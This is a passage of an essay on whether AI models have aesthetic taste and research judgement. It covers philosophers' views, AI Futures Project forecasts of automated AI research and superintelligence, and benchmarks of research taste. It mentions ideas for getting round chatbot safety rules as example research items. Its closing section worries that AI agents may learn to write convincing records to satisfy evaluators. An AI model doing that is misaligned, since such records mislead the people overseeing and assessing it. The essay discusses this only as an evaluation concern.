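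"Experience" can mean contact with the work or a felt response to it. A model that has read only reviews of a painting lacks contact, which an examiner can address by supplying the image and choosing a painting that has no reviews. A lack of feeling is harder to address. Kant holds that a judge has to feel the pleasure herself and that no argument can replace it. Sibley compares the man without taste to a deaf man, who has no reason of his own to avoid noisy places. If a model feels nothing, it likewise has no reason of its own to prefer a good picture to a bad one, however often it correctly picks the better one.

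The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we sometimes judge works by induction or on authority, as when someone expects a film to be good because she has liked the director's others. These judgements rest indirectly on felt responses, either her own or somebody else's. A model's verdicts could also rest indirectly on the responses of the millions of people whose writing it learned from. Such second-hand verdicts can be accurate, and an editor with four hundred manuscripts to read could use them.

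The reply doesn't make the model a judge of taste in Kant's sense but, as with emotional skill, a lack of feeling matters to an employer only if it affects the work. The tests for people don't measure feeling either, so a bored student who picks Meier's originals correctly gets full marks.

But feeling might still affect performance in one task, judging new kinds of art. The first admirers of the Impressionists had little authority to rely on and few earlier cases to generalise from. They liked the pictures, though most professionals disagreed. A model that has learned to predict other people's responses has nothing comparable to set against the consensus, unless it can infer from past responses how people will come to feel about something new. If machines did as well as the best critics when the sealed lists were opened, that would be strong evidence that a critic can find new merit without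 feeling it.

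## Judgement as a separate measure

*Judgement* is the ability to decide what matters and what to do when goals, evidence or rules leave the answer open. It differs from skill and taste. Suppose the best of a thousand first novels contains a cruel and recognisable portrait of a politician's brother, who might sue. A copy-editor with skill can correct every sentence, and a critic with taste can see how good the book is, but the publisher needs judgement to decide whether to print it.

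*Research taste* is the ability to choose research questions and experiments that turn out to be worth pursuing. It is closer to judgement than to aesthetic taste, because researchers must decide how to spend time and money when the evidence is incomplete. Some forecasters quantify it in their models of AI progress, which makes it the easiest kind of judgement to discuss with data.

### Reckoning and judgement

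The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes two kinds of intelligence, reckoning and judgement, in the talk abstract *Reckoning and Judgment*. Reckoning is the calculation that computers excel at, and he includes both deep learning and older AI in it. The University of Toronto, where he was a professor, summarises his idea of judgement as deliberative thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". This definition is more demanding than the one above, which a person with no ethical commitments could meet by choosing well.

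One objection is that judgement is only harder reckoning. Let q be the chance that the politician's brother sues and wins, b the publisher's gain if he doesn't, and c her loss if he does. On average she comes out ahead by printing the book if

(1 − q) × b > q × c, which is the same as q < b / (b + c)

If losing in court would cost four times what the book would otherwise earn, she should print it only if q is below 20%. Once she has the three numbers, she needs only arithmetic to decide. Finding the numbers may also be a kind of calculation, one that people do without noticing, and a machine could perhaps learn it from thousands of past decisions.

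The objection is convincing about q but less so about c, which depends on how much the brother's distress should count as well as on the legal bill. The formula also compares only two options, and a good publisher might think of a third, such as asking the author to change the character. But a chatbot could easily suggest that too, and chess has shown that a calculating machine can succeed at something that seems to need thought.

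According to Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, a review of his 2019 book, Smith thinks faster calculation wouldn't help because the barrier lies in how algorithms engage with the world. A program that wrongly advises the publisher to print doesn't have to face the brother or lose its business. This difference is real, but it concerns who answers for a decision. Researchers can test the quality of the decisions separately, without settling whether a machine can be committed to anything.

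### How forecasters separate coding from research taste

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, already treats the two abilities separately. The scenario's supporting document, AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, defined a "superhuman coder" by its speed at coding tasks in AI research, and specified that these include "experiment implementation but not ideation/prioritization". The group's later model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), has a series of milestones:

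| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Match the top human researcher's research taste and automate all AI research and development |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceed the project's best researcher by twice that person's lead over the median researcher |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Do virtually all cognitive tasks at least as well as the top human experts |
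| Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) | Exceed the best humans by twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Only the first two milestones depend directly on the distinction between coding and taste. The TED-AI and ASI dates rely on the AI Futures Project's translation from research ability to general ability, which the project warns is very rough.

In the model, coding skill and computing power determine how many experiments a company can run, and research taste determines how much it gains from each one. The two multiply:

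research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

The unit of taste is the median human researcher, who has a taste of 1. In the original settings, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has a taste of 3.7, which means that her experiments are worth 3.7 times as much. For someone z standard deviations above the median, taste is roughly

T = 3.7^(z / 3.1)

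In the model, taste one standard deviation above the median leads to experiments about 1.5 times as valuable as a typical researcher's, and taste 9.3 standard deviations above leads to experiments about 51 times as valuable. The first is within human experience. Nobody knows whether experiments 51 times as valuable exist, although the model puts an upper limit on taste.

Taste has the most influence on the forecast after AI has taken over the research. Write S for software efficiency, m for the number of times taste doubles each time S doubles, and β for how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If coding and computing power stay fixed, then

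growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m − β)

If m is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, which the AI Futures Project calls a *taste-only singularity*. If β is larger, progress from taste alone slows down. With forecaster Eli Lifland's 2025 settings, successive doublings got faster in 38% of simulations. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before.

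Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, show how sensitive the results are to this one rate. In the settings that Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, was using in August 2026, taste doubles about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Jaffe and Sherburn replaced the 8 with 4.6, an estimate from their own benchmark. This raised the chance of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moved the median date for ASI from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, partly because it assumes that the kinds of taste they didn't measure improve equally fast.

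A forecast can also treat research taste and software engineering as one ability, as METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does. As a result, the model can predict when AI will take over the research but not how fast progress will be afterwards. METR points out that an uncertain assumption about time horizons could move the AI Futures Model's date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, so modelling taste separately doesn't make the earlier part of the forecast more certain.

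### The August and November forecasts

The AI Futures Project responded to that weakness in August with *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), which added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other uses *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up their programmers. Kokotajlo estimated current uplift at 2, expected the excess over 1 to double every five months, and guessed that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

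The forecasters then weighted the methods and added their own opinions. Their dates for the Automated Coder assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

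Kokotajlo's median had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Three people who share a model and know each other's arguments still differ by more than two years on the median and by forty on the last column.

In November they moved again, by much more. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues take to mean that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.

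All the forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The 2027 forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", but the forecasters urge companies and governments to create one. If a slowdown happened and no Superhuman AI Researcher arrived during 2027, the forecast would not have been wrong.

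A simple extrapolation of research taste gives July or September 2027, depending on how uncertainty is treated, and other simple methods give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. In the full model, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027 when only simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026 are kept. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026 makes that date later.

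The February date deserves the least trust. Even Kokotajlo's settings had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, so the filter keeps a small and unusual set of simulations. If the model is wrong about how AI speeds up research, those simulations may match the observed pace for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues say they wrote the update quickly and hadn't reached firm conclusions about why the model's forecast had been too slow. The level of AI research taste in these simulations is also inferred rather than tested. In the median case, the model puts it level with a median researcher's in September 2026 because that would help explain the observed pace.

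### Predicting which ideas will work

Researchers have started to test judgement directly. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models a research goal and two ideas from a published paper, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety rules, and asked them to predict which idea had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. At least one idea in each pair was newer than the model's training data.

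Standard models did no better than chance. The team trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers, and this version was right 77% of the time. On 45 pairs about language models, it scored 64.4%, compared with 48.9% for the majority verdict of five human experts.

The difference is only seven pairs, and the experts spent about nine minutes on each pair. Individual experts sided with the majority of their group of five 75.1% of the time, only slightly more often than the 69% or so expected if all five had tossed coins. The result is therefore better evidence that the task is hard for people than that the machine has excellent judgement.

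The trained system resembles Deep Blue more than a senior researcher. It chooses between two of other people's ideas, on benchmarks they thought worth improving. It also succeeded by training on verdicts alone, and its accuracy fell back to about 48% when the team trained it to reason before answering. Such a system could still save a laboratory a lot of money, and it was right 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas, though there were only 35 of those. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also trains models to shortlist ideas before anyone tests them, but uses much smaller ones.

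Other tests use people's opinions as the right answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton had ten AI safety researchers score research proposals written by a model, then kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher clearly preferred one. Other researchers agreed with those preferences 77% of the time. The models tested matched them 41% to 60% of the time, with Anthropic's Fable 5 scoring highest.

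If all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would be expected to score about 60% on 92 pairs by luck. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and a similar rise in a second version of the test makes pure luck less likely. The human standard is also uncertain. The researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before they discussed their disagreements, and the 77% applies only to the clearest cases.

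*TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) ranks papers by how fast they gather citations instead of using panels. This method is objective and takes little effort, but a paper can gather citations because its topic is fashionable or because many people want to refute it.

Models also do poorly at forks in a longer project. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), 14 models compared two branches whose recorded outcomes clearly differed. Chance was 50%, and they averaged 58.1% in engineering and 50.9% in research. On another type of fork, they did worse in engineering (35.9%) than in research (50.8%).

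### Choosing experiments one after another

Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark gives a much more flattering picture. It has eight research problems, such as selecting text to train a language model on. The model under test only describes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every participant, carries them out. Each participant gets 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, without AI help, and the best attempt became the standard. The main score is

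compute multiplier = the expert's computing time to reach a result / the model's computing time to reach it

A model scores 2 if it needs 20 hours to reach the result the expert reached in 40. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

The compute multiplier of leading models has doubled every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models now reach the experts' results much sooner than before, but progress in surpassing them has been slower.

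Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. None of the 540 solutions by models contained a major component that was new to the literature. None of the human solutions did either, so the problems may not have required invention.

The same model can do well on one test of research taste and poorly on another. Claude Opus 5 had a multiplier of 1.12 on four of Jaffe and Sherburn's problems, about level with the best human attempts, but was indistinguishable from guessing on the proposals that Baig and colleagues collected. A likely reason is that a model that gets a score after every experiment can correct a poor first choice, whereas a model comparing two proposals has one chance and no results to learn from. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so that models had to work out for themselves what to measure, Opus 5's multiplier fell to 0.54. With only four problems, this drop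 isn't statistically significant, but it is in the direction one would expect if deciding what counts as progress is a separate difficulty.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction between doing research and deciding what to research. In September 2026 it announced an "automated research intern" that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, and added that "people still set our research priorities". This describes how OpenAI works but doesn't prove that its models would set worse priorities. A company might leave that decision to people because someone has to be accountable for spending a billion dollars on computing.

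### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments also test judgement without relying on a panel's opinion. Entrants give probabilities for events whose outcomes nobody can look up yet, and the organisers later score the forecasts against what happened, usually with the Brier score. A model can't have memorised the outcomes, and writing persuasively doesn't improve its score.

Entrants can still use shortcuts to score well in a forecasting tournament. If 10% of the events happen, an entrant who says 10% every time gets a Brier score of 0.09, which looks impressive next to the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. A program could also do well by copying the average of the human forecasts. Organisers therefore need to compare entrants with these simple rules as well as with experts, and to prevent entrants from seeing other people's forecasts.

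In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) did something similar within AI research. Six models read seven recent papers, proposed 415 small follow-up experiments, and forecast whether each would pass a threshold the model itself had set. A separate program then attempted all the experiments, including those the models had ranked last. The forecasts were better than the base rate, but not measurably better than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the registered plans. Devising an experiment therefore gave a model no clear advantage in predicting its result.

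The models were worse at using what they knew. Their top-ranked experiment was the most valuable one more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke couldn't show that the rankings beat taking the first experiment each model had written down. Other models judged the experiments' value, so this part of the test is less objective than the forecasts.

Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict an experiment's score, rather than a probability, from its description and the scores of earlier experiments. The best models have closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess, which repeats the last score, and the lowest error that random variation allows. If the trend holds, models will have closed 90% of the gap by about October 2030. The study has no human forecasters, so the comparison by Wen and colleagues remains more useful for judging whether models predict research results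 better than experts do.

In the publisher's case, a tournament would test only her estimate of q, the chance that the brother sues and wins. Two publishers could agree that q is 15% and still make opposite decisions because one cares more about how the book would affect the brother. Tournament organisers also choose the question, set its deadline and state what would settle it, whereas the publisher's hardest task may be noticing that the portrait is recognisable at all. She would also have to answer for the harm if she were wrong, while a tournament entrant would lose only a few points.

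### What separate scores would add

Separate dates for the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher show which ability people expect to come last, which a single date for human-level AI does not. A company with only the Automated Coder could run ten times as many experiments as before. If it chose them half as well, it would have only five times the research effort under the AI Futures Model, which multiplies the two factors.

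On Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark, a model's ECI predicts its compute multiplier almost well enough to make a separate measure of judgement unnecessary. But before the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, a ten-point rise in ECI went with an increase of about 1.6 times in the multiplier, and since then it has gone with an increase of about 4.5 times. Forecasters who relied on the old relationship, without testing judgement separately, would have missed this change.

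A separate score for judgement can also become another narrow threshold. If a test of "research judgement" consisted of picking the better of two ideas, Wen and colleagues' system would pass it, though it can do little else. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their problems secret for this reason, and they note that AI companies may not yet be training models for experimental taste. Once companies do train for it, a high score will be weaker evidence of judgement elsewhere. Headlines could also repeat "2.3 times the best expert" without mentioning that the result comes from a test with eight problems, a single chip and clean scoring, just as they left out the details of the survey's translation item.

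*AI shifts scientific excellence from output to judgement* (2026) raises the same worry about people, since any standardised task can become "another signal to imitate". It recommends checking how researchers respond to changed assumptions, contradictory evidence and failed replications. It also recommends recording the options they rejected and the times a person overruled the machine. Evaluators could do both with AI agents, but an agent may learn to write convincing records. It would be better to plant a failed replication halfway through a project, without warning, and see whether the agent changes its plan.
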